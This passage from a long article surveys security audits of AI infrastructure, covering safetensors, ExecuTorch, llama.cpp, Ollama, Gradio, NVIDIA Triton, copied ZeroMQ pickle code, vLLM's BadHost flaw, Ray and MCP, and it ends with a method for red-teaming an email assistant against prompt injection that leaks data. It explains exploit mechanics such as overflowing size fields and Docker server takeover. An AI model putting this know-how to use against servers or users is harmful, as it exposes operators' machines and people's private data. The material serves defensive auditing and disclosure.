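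A polyglot is a file that is valid in two formats. Dahlgren and colleagues made four, each valid as safetensors and as one of Keras, PDF, ZIP or TFRecords. The PDF of their report is also a valid ZIP archive containing the four examples.

A low-severity finding has a similar effect but involves only one file format. The JSON standards don't specify what a reader should do when the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejects a header with duplicate names, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular Go reader uses the first. Two safetensors readers built on different JSON libraries could therefore load different tensors from the same file.

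Trail of Bits checked the repairs on 26 April and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The library now rejects files with anything after the last tensor. For duplicate names, Hugging Face improved the documentation, which helps people who write other programs to read the format, though they don't have to follow it. The remaining finding was that the library accepts empty tensors. Hugging Face fixed this, then reversed the fix after discovering that PyTorch itself produces models with them.

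Dahlgren and colleagues also wanted changes to the format, including a version number and a signature at the start of each file to identify its type. Because files start with the header length, an attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature, as long as it stays under the library's limit on header size. The auditors presented these changes as general recommendations rather than numbered findings, so the fix review doesn't cover them.

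### "Significant flaws" and "safe"

Dahlgren and colleagues wrote in their summary that the audit had found "significant flaws". The sponsors announced the same audit with a headline calling safetensors safe and ready to become the default.

Both statements are defensible. The auditors were describing the code as it stood in March, while the sponsors were describing it after the repairs and comparing it with pickle. The sponsors wanted to know whether a model file could take over the computer that loaded it, and the auditors found no way to do that through the library. A file that passes inspection as one model and runs as another is a different danger, and it seems fair to call it "significant".

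Still, the announcement's headline claimed more than the evidence supported. Two people had spent one week on the library, and EleutherAI conceded further down that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. According to the announcement, the audit had also found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That was true of the library itself, but the audit did find such a flaw in a script in the same repository.

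### The converter

The script, `convert.py`, turns PyTorch models into safetensors files to make them safer. It has to load the original file first, and it did so without PyTorch's restricted mode, so code in a malicious model could run during the conversion.

The auditors left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own site. This is odd, because Hugging Face had helped commission the audit and could presumably have told them. The auditors recommended adding a warning in the short term and, in the long term, either using the restricted mode or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

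HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes an attack on Hugging Face's public conversion service, which ran the script's code behind a web page. The confirmation request appeared only when someone ran the script from the command line. On the web page, anyone could submit any public model for conversion, including models that belonged to other people. The official conversion bot, an automated account, then proposed the converted file to the model's owner.

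HiddenLayer's researchers first tested a malicious PyTorch model on a local copy of the conversion service. The service rejected conversions when the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%, so they had the model replace the function that made this check. They then submitted a model to the real service and got its machine to send a web request to an address they controlled. The bot's access token was on the same machine, and an attacker could have used it to pose as Hugging Face and propose altered models to any repository.

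The researchers didn't take the token. Using a separate test page of their own, they found that malicious code stayed in place for later visitors. They could not tell whether anyone had already carried out the attack. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, some of which Google and Microsoft had accepted. HiddenLayer promotes scanning as the remedy and has a commercial interest in the threat, but the researchers did run code on the live service.

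The auditors had described almost the same attack in their exploit scenario. They called the issue "resolved" because they considered the warning sufficient, but the dangerous call to `torch.load` stayed in the script.

### How far the format has spread

After the audit, the sponsors planned to install safetensors by default with Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and later to make it the default format for saving models. Hugging Face contributed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. In the announcement, the Linux Foundation described safetensors as one of the most widely adopted formats of its kind but gave no figures. Hugging Face's Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut called the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default", so safe formats are evidently not yet the default everywhere.

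Some newer tools also still use pickle. When Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch in early 2026, it found that the program's developer tools loaded records called ETRecords with unrestricted pickle. ExecuTorch is part of the PyTorch project, whose documentation had warned about pickle for years. The maintainers fixed the tools by turning on `weights_only`, the mode affected by CVE-2025-32434, so how well the fix protects users depends on their version of PyTorch.

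### How a size field overflows memory

ExecuTorch runs models on phones and small devices. Its model files use the PTE format, and its runtime is written in C++. C++ doesn't normally check whether a program is writing inside the right piece of memory, so a false size in a model file can do more damage than it would in a Rust program.

Computers store sizes in a fixed number of bits. With 64 bits, the largest possible value is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding one to it gives zero, just as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero after its highest number. Programmers call this integer overflow. Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026), in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, describe a high-severity finding that relies on it:

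1. The attacker's file declares a tensor with dimensions 2²¹, 2²¹ and 2²⁰, which makes 2⁶² elements. It also asks the runtime to set aside 64 bytes of memory.
2. The runtime multiplies the number of elements by four bytes each. The answer should be 2⁶⁴, but it overflows to zero.
3. The runtime checks whether zero bytes, starting at position 16, fit into a buffer of 64 bytes. They do.
4. An operation in the model fills the tensor with a chosen value. It counts elements rather than bytes, and the count is still 2⁶². After 12 elements the buffer is full, and the operation goes on writing over whatever comes next in memory.

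The auditors built this file and ran it. The program overwrote neighbouring memory until it reached an address it wasn't allowed to access, then crashed. The auditors argue that an attacker could choose the operation and the value to replace a function's address and run their own code, but they demonstrated only the crash. They rated the difficulty as medium. The maintainers fixed the flaw by checking every tensor when the program loads a model and rejecting any whose size would overflow.

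The safetensors auditors had found nearly the same multiplication three years earlier and rated it medium severity. In Rust code such as safetensors, an attacker can use it to interrupt the service but not to write to memory. Cygan and colleagues recommended a memory-safe language such as Rust for the next generation of ExecuTorch, and the comparison with safetensors supports that recommendation.

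### The ExecuTorch audit

OSTIF arranged the ExecuTorch audit with money from Alpha-Omega. Three Trail of Bits consultants spent nine engineer-weeks on it between 12 January and 11 February 2026. They reported 42 findings: eight of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined, which covered a large number of compiler warnings. They classed 32 of the findings as data validation failures.

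Many of these came from the way the code checked that a piece of data lies inside a file. It added the data's starting position to its length and compared the sum with the size of the file. An attacker can make that sum overflow. In the auditors' example, the file is 65,536 bytes long, and the data starts at a position 8,192 short of 2⁶⁴ and has a length of 73,728. The sum overflows to exactly 65,536, so the check passes and the program reads memory from before the start of the file. The fix is to check the position first and then compare the length with the space that remains, because the subtraction this requires cannot overflow.

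The auditors rated this example low severity and high difficulty because it affects a loader that mainly reads models built into a device's own software. They rated a separate finding about overflow in the data loaders high severity. Another high-severity flaw was a backwards comparison that let the runtime accept constant data that was too small. The maintainers fixed it by reversing the inequality.

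Five months before the audit began, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30405* (2025) recorded an integer overflow in the loading of ExecuTorch models, with a critical score of 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, records another overflow in model loading, with a score of 5.9. That score comes from a newer version of CVSS and assumes that the attack is local and needs some help from the victim. Both overflows pose much the same problem for someone who downloads models from strangers. The developers had fixed individual overflows without changing the coding habit that produced them.

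Cygan and colleagues said they had not covered every component of ExecuTorch and were convinced that more high-severity flaws remained. They examined four of the modules that connect it to particular hardware, but did not look closely at those for Apple's CoreML or Qualcomm's chips. They did not review the layers that connect it to Android and iOS at all. They told developers not to load models from untrusted sources until the validation had improved significantly.

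The final report of 25 June includes this advice and the results of the fix review. The maintainers had resolved 37 findings, partly resolved three and left two unresolved. The 37 included seven of the eight high-severity flaws. The eighth could corrupt memory through an old method of storing constants. Open-source builds had been changed to reject files that use this method, but the developers' internal builds still accepted them. One unresolved finding was an endless loop caused by a third-party library. The other remained open because the developers had not yet agreed on an upper limit for the number of dimensions in a tensor.

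This is a good repair rate for four months' work. OSTIF thanked the maintainers and told users to update to the latest release, but its announcement left out the auditors' most useful advice, the warning about untrusted models.

### Fuzzing a model parser

The auditors credited 23 of the 42 findings to fuzzing, including one they also credited to static analysis. Model files suit fuzzing because the program takes one block of bytes and does many calculations with it.

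First, the auditors wrote a harness, a small program that loads a block of bytes as a PTE file and runs the model inside. A language model produced the first draft. The tool libFuzzer then fed the harness altered files, recorded which parts of the code each one reached, and kept the files that reached new code to alter further.

Purely random changes would waste most of this effort. A PTE file contains a short signature, such as the characters `ET12`, and random bytes would match a given signature about once in four billion attempts. The auditors therefore gave the fuzzer a dictionary, also generated by the language model, of signatures, common sizes and operation names.

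The auditors compiled the ExecuTorch runtime with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Without it, a small error might damage some data and go unnoticed. They then reproduced each crash on a clean copy of ExecuTorch to make sure the test harness hadn't caused it.

ExecuTorch already had fuzz tests, and the safetensors library had fuzzers when Trail of Bits examined it. Having a few fuzzers evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried the right inputs. Cygan and colleagues found many severe flaws with what they called a relatively simple test, and recommended running fuzzers continuously as the code changes.

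Fuzzing found only two of the eight high-severity flaws. It missed the tensor whose size overflows to zero, probably because a fuzzer is unlikely to generate three dimensions that multiply to exactly the right number. Static analysis with ready-made Semgrep rules found nothing. But when the auditors wrote five new rules based on mistakes they had already seen in ExecuTorch, those rules found 26 more instances of known problems.

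### Ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp

The security company Cyera examined llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, on its own initiative. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) report ten vulnerabilities, which they found by studying three places where safer code passes data to C++: the link to Android apps, the web server, and the code that reads GGUF, llama.cpp's model format. Ollama, LM Studio and many other products use llama.cpp to run models, so its flaws can affect people who have never heard of it.

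The two vulnerabilities that the researchers stress most are use-after-free errors rather than size errors. In a use-after-free error, a program releases a piece of memory and then continues to use it. Both vulnerabilities are in llama.cpp's server, which can be set to unload an idle model to save memory. If a request arrives just before the server goes to sleep, one part of the program can confirm that the server is awake and begin to read the request while another part unloads the model. The first part then looks up words in a vocabulary that has already been unloaded.

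An attacker can try to fill the released memory with text from other requests, so that the server treats that text as part of the model. In their tests, Tokarev and Itach managed this about once in a hundred attempts. This gave them some control over where the server read from, but running code would have required at least one more weakness. Both flaws score 9.2 under the latest version of CVSS, which seems high for a typical user because the attack works only if the operator has switched on the sleep setting.

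The researchers got further on Android. The llama.cpp project had published sample code for app developers in which one task could release the model's working memory while another was still using it. This could happen, for example, if a user left the chat screen before the model had finished. Tokarev and Itach report using this flaw to run code with the app's own privileges. The flaw was in the layer between the runtime and the phone, the kind of layer that the ExecuTorch auditors had left out.

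### Patches and the maintainers' side

On 1 June 2026, Tokarev and Itach tested a current build and found five of the ten vulnerabilities unpatched, including both server flaws. They did not give a newer status when they published the work on 7 August. They had written their own patches for the five and released them publicly.

Cyera's researchers say they sent the first report in July 2025, and the maintainers closed it the following January without a fix. They reported the server flaws around April 2026, and the maintainers closed that report about a month later, also without a fix. Cyera couldn't complete the disclosure process with the project, so it obtained CVE identifiers through another company, VulnCheck. The article isn't entirely consistent about these identifiers, since the number it gives for the Android flaw is outside the range it lists for the ten.

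Tokarev and Itach do not quote the maintainers or give their reasons, but the timeline suggests some. The maintainers closed the Android reports on the day they received them, three weeks after replacing the sample code. Closing a report about code that is no longer in the project is reasonable, although the researchers consider the replacement only a partial fix. The July 2025 report concerned a multiplication that overflows if an application requests an enormous number of sequences. Maintainers could argue that the application should check its own request, and Cyera advises developers to do so.

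Closing the report about the server is harder to justify. The sleep setting was only a few months old, it was part of the official program, and a stranger could reach the flaw over a network. The maintainers may have thought nobody should expose the server to strangers, but the researchers say people commonly run it without authentication. Cyera advises operators who accept requests from untrusted users to leave the setting off until there is a fix.

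The ExecuTorch maintainers fixed a far larger share of their findings, perhaps partly because of how the audit was arranged. They met the auditors throughout the work and knew that a fix review would follow. The llama.cpp maintainers received unsolicited reports, with no scheduled meetings or fix review. Even a prompt fix would not have reached everyone, because dozens of projects had copied the old Android sample into their own code, and each has to replace its copy separately.

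## Auditing model servers and web interfaces

Many programs that now answer requests over a network began as tools for one person at one computer. That person usually owned the machine, chose the model and typed the requests, so the program didn't need a password. Once other people can reach the program, its code may be wrong to assume that everyone who connects is allowed to, that the machines it exchanges messages with can be trusted, and that the files it receives are well formed.

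Ollama, a popular program for running language models at home, shows two of these assumptions failing together. Its Windows client listens at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to talk to itself, and Ollama has no login of its own. An operator who wants to share a model with colleagues can open it to the network, and then anyone who can reach the machine has the owner's powers. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw, found by Cyera, that takes three ordinary requests to exploit:

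1. The attacker uploads a model file that declares a tensor much larger than the file itself.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to build a new model from it. While converting the numbers, Ollama reads past the end of the file's data and copies whatever lies next in memory into the new model.
3. The attacker tells Ollama to upload the finished "model" to a server they control.

The stolen memory may contain passwords for other services and other users' conversations. Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents such reads, but the developers had used Go's `unsafe` package in this part of the code to bypass the checks. Requiring a login would have stopped strangers at the first step of the attack, and comparing two lengths would have blocked the second step for all users. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

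### The Gradio 5 audit

Gradio makes it even easier to put a local program on the internet. A researcher who adds `share=True` to the line that launches a page gets a public web address for a program still running on their own machine. According to Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024), more than 470,000 Gradio apps were also running on Spaces, the company's hosting service, by October 2024. Until then, the Gradio team had patched flaws as outsiders reported them.

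Trail of Bits spent four engineer-weeks auditing Gradio 5's code in July 2024. The audit covered four scenarios: an app running locally, an app on Spaces or another server, an app shared through a link, and an attack on the automated process that builds and releases Gradio. *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (Trail of Bits, 2024) lists the questions the auditors started from: whether an attacker could read any file on the user's machine, send requests into the user's internal network, bypass the login, or guess a share link.

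Trail of Bits' catalogue entry, *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024), lists 27 findings: eight of high severity, one medium, eleven low, six informational and one undetermined. Hugging Face sorted the eight high-severity findings by scenario.

| Where the app runs | Flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Locally | The check on requests from other websites did not run if the request carried a cookie | Steal a logged-in user's access token |
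| Locally | The same check accepted requests whose origin was given as "null" | Steal a logged-in user's access token |
| On a server | The server fetched any web address a visitor supplied | Read pages on the internal network |
| On a server | Visitors could upload web pages and scripts | Run a script in another user's browser and take over the account |
| On a server | Two requests arriving close together could change the app's address | Divert users to the attacker's server |
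| On a server | Some output components returned any file whose path they were given | Read files on the machine |
| Behind a share link | Weak encryption between the user's machine and the sharing server | Read or alter traffic |
| Behind a share link | A web server setting exposed internal programs | Take over the server that sets up the links |

Running a program locally doesn't make it safe, as the first two rows show. Suppose the botanist has Leafbox open in one browser tab and a malicious website in another. Because both pages run in the same browser on the same computer, a script on the malicious page can send requests to Leafbox. Browsers normally stop the script from reading the replies unless Leafbox permits it, but Gradio gave that permission to sites that should not have had it. Gradio didn't check whether a site should have permission when the request carried a cookie, which browsers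 use to show that a user has logged in. This left logged-in users' accounts open to theft.

### One flaw behind every share link

Finding 19, the worst of the eight, was outside the software that users install. When a researcher asks for a share link, Gradio first contacts a server run by the Gradio team, which replies with the address of a second server. The researcher's computer opens a tunnel to the second server, and visitors reach the app through the tunnel.

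The first server ran nginx, a program that receives web requests and passes them to other programs on the same machine. Its settings let outsiders choose which program received their requests. A request to `2376.gradio.app` went to port 2376, where Docker was listening. Docker runs programs in isolated compartments called containers. It required no password because the server's owners expected only local programs to reach it.

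Anyone who can send commands to Docker can start a container with full privileges and mount the host machine's entire disk in it. The auditors did this and gained complete control of the server. An attacker could have changed the address the server gave out and routed every new tunnel through their own machine, which could then record each uploaded file and chat.

A researcher could have read all of Gradio's Python code without finding this flaw, and upgrading Gradio would not have fixed it. Testing it also required the owner's permission, because breaking into someone else's live server is a crime in most countries. This is a strong argument for audits ordered by the owner.

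After the audit, the Gradio team deleted code and settings that remained on the server from an older sharing system. The team also encrypted the tunnels, began deploying its servers automatically, and added Semgrep, CodeQL and fuzz tests to its routine checks. Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes and judged that the team had sufficiently addressed every reported issue.

### Web flaws and the skills to find them

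The audit's 27 findings concern file paths, uploads, cookies, encryption, server settings and passwords left in code repositories. None involves a model's weights or training, and an experienced website auditor would recognise nearly all of them. The findings therefore give little support to Trail of Bits' leaflet on the audit, which tells clients that flaws in AI systems differ significantly from traditional bugs and that they need a team with specialised expertise to find them.

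ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* covers two critical flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies route requests to several model providers. One let a user with read-only access reach the administrator's functions, and the other let any user redirect requests, with the company's keys attached, to a server of their choice. Check Point, which reported the flaws, said that both belonged to "well understood classes of security error".

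Knowing how people use AI tools helped in auditing Gradio, mainly in judging which flaws mattered and which fixes users would accept. A Gradio app passes a visitor's input to a Python function and shows the result through an output component. If a beginner's function simply returns what the visitor typed, and the component treats text as the path of a file to display, a visitor can type the path of a password file and receive the file. Such an app resembles the first example in most tutorials, but a web specialist might not guess that it is typical. The auditors also could not expect beginners to write their own security policies, so the protection had to come from defaults that worked for private apps, public apps and apps embedded in other sites.

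### Before and after the audit

Some of the flaws resembled ones reported earlier. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024), the security company Horizon3 reported on 17 December 2023 a way to read files from Gradio servers, and Gradio published a fix three days later. The same advisory covered a flaw that let attackers make the server fetch addresses of their choice. GitLab's *CVE-2024-4325* (2024) records another flaw of that kind on 6 June 2024, in the `/queue/join` endpoint. A month later, the auditors found that the server could again be made to fetch arbitrary addresses through `/queue/join`. The advisory for their finding, reproduced in Corgea's *Gradio vulnerable to SSRF in the path parameter of /queue/join*, says that Gradio also saved whatever it fetched to the local disk. The team had responded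 quickly each time without changing the habit that produced the flaws, so the new automatic checks were probably more useful than any individual fix.

The audit also missed at least one flaw in Gradio's login functions, where it had reported a different flaw of medium severity. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026) describes a leak that affected versions from 4.16.0 until 6.6.0, so it was present before the audit and in the release that followed. Gradio has a button for logging in with a Hugging Face account. To let developers try it at home, Gradio imitated the login by placing the developer's own access token in the visitor's cookie. On a laptop the developer and the visitor are the same person, but on a public server outside Spaces, any stranger who visited the login page received the owner's token. Tenable's *Gradio* adds that the cookie's signature relied on a secret written into the program.

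### Three megabytes to crash Triton

Model servers are often written in C++ for speed, so they can have memory errors as well as web flaws. *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes two memory errors in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, that an unauthenticated attacker could trigger over the network. An engineer found them in 2025, during his first month at Trail of Bits, after picking Triton for a training exercise.

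The engineer began by running Semgrep with public rules. One rule flagged `alloca`, a function that reserves space on the stack, an area of working memory with a small size limit. Triton reserved 16 bytes there for each piece in which a request was stored. A normal request is stored in one piece, so he at first thought the problem was theoretical.

He then remembered that the HTTP standard lets web clients split a request into any number of chunks. A chunk carrying a single character takes six bytes to send, but could make Triton reserve 16 bytes of stack memory. His test program sent 523,800 of these chunks, or about three megabytes of traffic. They took up 8.4 million bytes of stack, nearly all of the eight megabytes that Linux normally allows, and the server crashed.

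The vulnerable code handled ordinary requests for a model's answer, and login was optional on most routes and off by default. At least one of the bugs had been in Triton for over five years. NVIDIA moved the data to the heap, a larger part of memory, made the server return an error when it runs out of space, and added tests to catch similar mistakes. It released the fix on 4 August 2025.

Both flaws scored 9.8 out of 10, which overstates what the engineer demonstrated. He built a tool that tried many arrangements of chunks and recorded each crash, but he never managed to run code on the server. However, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a separate chain of flaws that allowed an attacker without a login to corrupt memory that Triton shares with one of its components, take over the server and steal the models on it.

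### ShadowMQ: a flaw that spread by copying

A large language model may not fit on one machine, so several processes share the work and pass messages to each other. Many inference servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version includes a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and uses pickle to rebuild the Python object inside it, so anyone who can send it a message can run code on the machine.

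In Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, Avi Lumelsky and colleagues report finding this pattern in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, and afterwards in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. For some of these they could trace the code from one project to the next, and the trail shows how copying defeats the usual warnings:

1. vLLM's programmers write a file that unpacks messages with pickle. It has no login, because the sender is supposed to be another part of vLLM.
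2. SGLang's programmers reuse the file. Their version opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM" and contains the same unsafe step.
3. Modular borrows from both projects for its own server.
4. Oligo reports the flaw in vLLM. The resulting entry, CVE-2025-30165, names vLLM as the affected product.
5. A company running SGLang checks its software against the CVE catalogue. The check compares product names and versions, finds no vLLM, and raises no alarm.

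An audit of vLLM alone would have covered only that project's code and reported the flaw only to its maintainers. Their fix would not have reached copies of the code in other projects, which have usually changed too much to accept the same patch. An audit of SGLang could have caught the flaw, but the auditors would have had to find it from scratch. With little effort, auditors can turn each serious finding into a search rule and run it over projects known to share code with the audited one, starting with any file marked "adapted from".

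Oligo's evidence doesn't fully support its claim that the flaws arose "because one project copied another's code". The evidence is convincing for SGLang and Modular. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) goes further by tracing the root cause to Meta's code, but nothing in Oligo's account shows that vLLM copied from Meta. Two teams could easily have chosen the same one-line function independently. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them evidently on production servers, though an open connection doesn't prove that the program behind it uses pickle.

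The fixes varied in scope. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that hold only data. NVIDIA kept pickle but required each message to carry a code computed from a shared secret. This blocks senders who don't have the secret, but every machine remains exposed to any peer that an attacker has already taken over. vLLM made a newer engine the default, which protects users of that engine. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve, a research project, had none.

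Flaws can survive in the same way inside a single project. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a vLLM flaw in handling web addresses and local files. The flaw is described as the same class as three earlier ones, "in a code path the patches missed".

### The vLLM audit

Derek Zimmer of OSTIF offered vLLM a free audit in the forum post *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. A maintainer replied that the project was open to it but most needed help fixing its existing issues. Zimmer promised help with those issues too.

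On 27 January 2026, while auditing vLLM's source code, X41 D-Sec found a flaw that it named BadHost. The cause was in Starlette, a separate library. Much of the Python software that serves language models uses FastAPI, which is built on Starlette.

A web request states separately which site it is for, called the host, and which page it wants, called the path. Starlette joined the two into one address and then split the address again to recover the path. A question mark in a web address ends the path, so an attacker can move the split by adding one to the host:

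| | Normal request | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Host sent | `foo` | `foo?` |
| Path sent | `/admin` | `/admin` |
| Address after joining | `http://foo/admin` | `http://foo?/admin` |
| Path seen by the security check | `/admin` | empty |
| Page delivered | none, access refused | `/admin` |

The check tests the recovered path, which isn't protected, and lets the request through. The routing code uses the original path and delivers `/admin`. In vLLM, this let anyone use the model without the key the operator had set, as the project's advisory explains (CIRCL, *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6*, 2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 and the severity score as 9.1.

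Starlette's own advisory scored the same mistake at 6.5, or moderate. SecWest's *BadHost* calls this a material understatement and reports that the discoverers consider the flaw critical. The scores measure different things. Starlette by itself only returned incorrect text, and the harm depends on whether a program uses that text to decide who gets access. Common web servers such as nginx reject the malformed host by default, so commercial websites behind them are usually safe. Researchers often run model servers without such a server in front, on laboratory networks they regard as private, so the higher score is a better guide for them.

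Starlette's maintainer received the report on 4 February, proposed a patch on 1 March and released it on 21 May. SecWest criticizes the delay and the quiet release. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) is more sympathetic and calls the case a "responsibility gap", because the maintainer owed nothing to the thousands of projects that would each have had to protect themselves if he had declined to act. OSTIF published further details because people were slow to update. Even so, a shared library is much easier to repair than copied code. Programs that use Starlette list it among their components, so one patch and one CVE can reach them all, whereas Oligo had to track down each copy of the vLLM file.

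According to OSTIF's disclosure, which doesn't give the total number of flaws the audit found, a senior expert found this one by manual analysis. The decision to trace it into a third-party library was at least as important. The YOLOv7 auditors had excluded third-party libraries, as many auditors do. Under that rule, vLLM might have received a local fix while the library's other users stayed exposed.

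### When two valid requests collide

One kind of flaw in model servers does require specialised knowledge. To keep expensive processors busy, an inference server groups requests from different customers and computes the answers together. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer built at the University of Maryland that sends a server many overlapping requests. Each request is valid by itself, so a tool that tests them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

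The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang and reported 16 vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten, and four have CVE identifiers. In some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session, and in others the server silently corrupted the answer to an unrelated question. Users tend to mistake such answers for hallucinations. GitLab's list includes a similar bug in vLLM, where an integer overflow in a GPU calculation could copy part of one customer's result into another's. The Gradio auditors' skills would be of limited use here, because an auditor has to understand how the server schedules its work and reuses memory between requests.

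### Ray and the disputed CVE

Maintainers and researchers agreed about the flaws above, but they have disagreed about Ray, Anyscale's framework for running Python programs across many machines. Ray has an interface for submitting jobs, which can contain any command. In 2023, researchers reported that the interface had no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the whole cluster. Anyscale disputed the report, which became CVE-2023-48022.

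Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run submitted code and that, under the documentation's instructions, users were responsible for keeping it inside a strictly controlled network and securing that network. The researchers replied that many users had not done so. ShadowRay, an attack campaign that Oligo named and made public in 2024, confirmed this, as attackers used exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency. The dispute made matters worse because some scanning tools leave out disputed entries, so their users got no warning.

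Anyscale later released a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed, and in late 2025 Ray gained an optional login. Anyscale's position was defensible under the earlier definition of a vulnerability, since Ray did nothing its owner had meant to prevent. But a threat model is a prediction about who will be able to reach a program, and by 2024 Ray's had been wrong so often that the documentation was no longer an adequate defence.

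vLLM had a smaller case of the same kind. In March 2026, a user of huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, reported that a stranger could call any method on vLLM's worker processes through an interface named `collective_rpc`. The report was marked "not applicable". That decision looks reasonable because vLLM's documentation reserves the interface for a development mode that an operator has to switch on, whereas Ray's job interface was part of normal use.

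### Models that bring their own code

A new model sometimes needs Python code that the standard libraries don't yet include, so its creators put that code in the repository alongside the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM will run it if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The maintainers defend the option on the grounds that it is off by default and its name is a warning. Researchers reply that a model's instructions often tell users to switch it on, and that people copy the line without reading the model's code.

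The maintainers have the stronger argument, as long as the option works. A user who turns it on has made a choice, even if a careless one. If a repository can run code while the option is off, the user has had no choice, and nobody disputes that this is a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes such a flaw in vLLM, which loaded one of a model's mathematical functions by a name that the model supplied, much as YOLOv7 did with its layers. vLLM checked the name with Python's `assert` statement, but Python skips every `assert` in optimised mode, so a malicious model could run code on a server using that mode. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

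### Local servers in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard created by Anthropic for connecting language models to tools. A tool can run as a "local server", a program on the user's machine that an application starts by running a command from its settings. In 2026 the security company OX Security argued that the protocol's official code was vulnerable because it runs whatever command it receives. Anthropic answered that this was the expected behaviour and that each application must decide whose commands to accept.

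Anthropic is right about laptops, because users may run any program they like on their own machines. But when a company builds a website on the same code and lets visitors add tools through a form, a visitor's command runs on the company's server. OX Security wanted a restriction in the shared code, which would have protected all such products at once. Anthropic left the design as it was, so the makers of each affected product had to fix the vulnerability themselves. Starlette's maintainer had faced much the same choice that spring and made the fix centrally. That decision was easier because no legitimate request has a question mark in its host, whereas a protocol for starting local programs has to be able to start them.

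## Auditing applications and agents built on language models

Once a language model can start programs, read email or browse the web, an application's source code no longer fully determines what it does. In the original Leafbox, an auditor could follow a file name from the upload form to the command line and point to the missing check. In an agent, the path from input to action runs through the model, which is open to prompt injection. An auditor can tell from the code that a stranger's email reaches the model and that the model can send mail, but not whether a particular email will cause it to do so.

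A language model can respond differently to the same input because it usually picks each small piece of its output at random from several likely candidates. An attack that fails once may therefore work on a later attempt. Results can also change when the developer switches to a newer model, even if the rest of the application stays the same. An auditor therefore has to run experiments on the application as well as read its code.

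### Repeated attempts and success rates

Suppose the botanist adds an assistant to Leafbox that answers visitors' emails about their plants. The auditor first lists what the assistant can read (incoming email, the plant guide and visitors' accounts) and what it can do (search the accounts and send replies). Information can leave in those replies, or in a web address if the assistant can open one, because an address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The auditor can already see a danger from these lists, since any stranger can write to an assistant that has other people's details and can send mail.

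The auditor then defines a harm precisely enough for a program to detect. Here the harm might be that a stranger's email makes the assistant send out another visitor's home address. She creates a fake visitor whose address appears nowhere else, sends the assistant hostile emails, and has a script search everything that leaves the system for that address. She resets the assistant after each attempt so one email can't influence the next. Her report gives the number of attempts and successes, along with the emails, the model version and the settings, so someone else can repeat the test.

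A single successful attempt proves that the harm is possible, but a run of failures is harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor tries 50 times to make an assistant give away an address, and every attempt fails. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Her result therefore doesn't rule out an assistant that gives away the address once in every 50 attempts on average.

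To work out which success rates she can rule out after *n* failures in a row, an auditor solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the success rate at which that many straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. The answer is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rates that become implausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 50 | Above 5.8% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
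| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

The number of attempts an audit needs depends on how often an attacker can try. At a success rate of 1%, someone who sends 10,000 emails would collect about 100 addresses, so 300 failed attempts are weak evidence that an inbox open to the whole internet is safe.

The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the auditor's. Attackers can write other emails, and they will reuse any that work. Testing one email a thousand times shows little about how a better one would perform, so the auditor has to vary the wording as well as repeat each test. Success rates are probably most useful for judging fixes. If the same emails succeed 60 times in 200 before a fix and 4 times in 200 after it, the fix helped, but the harm can still happen.

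### A flaw with a faulty line and a flaw without one

Korczynski and Korczynski, of the consultancy Ada Logics, reviewed 25 open-source AI projects for Alpha-Omega and OSTIF in late 2024 and early 2025. They spent only four hours reading each project's code, and they don't say which project each finding belongs to. Two of their findings differ greatly in how easily they can be fixed.

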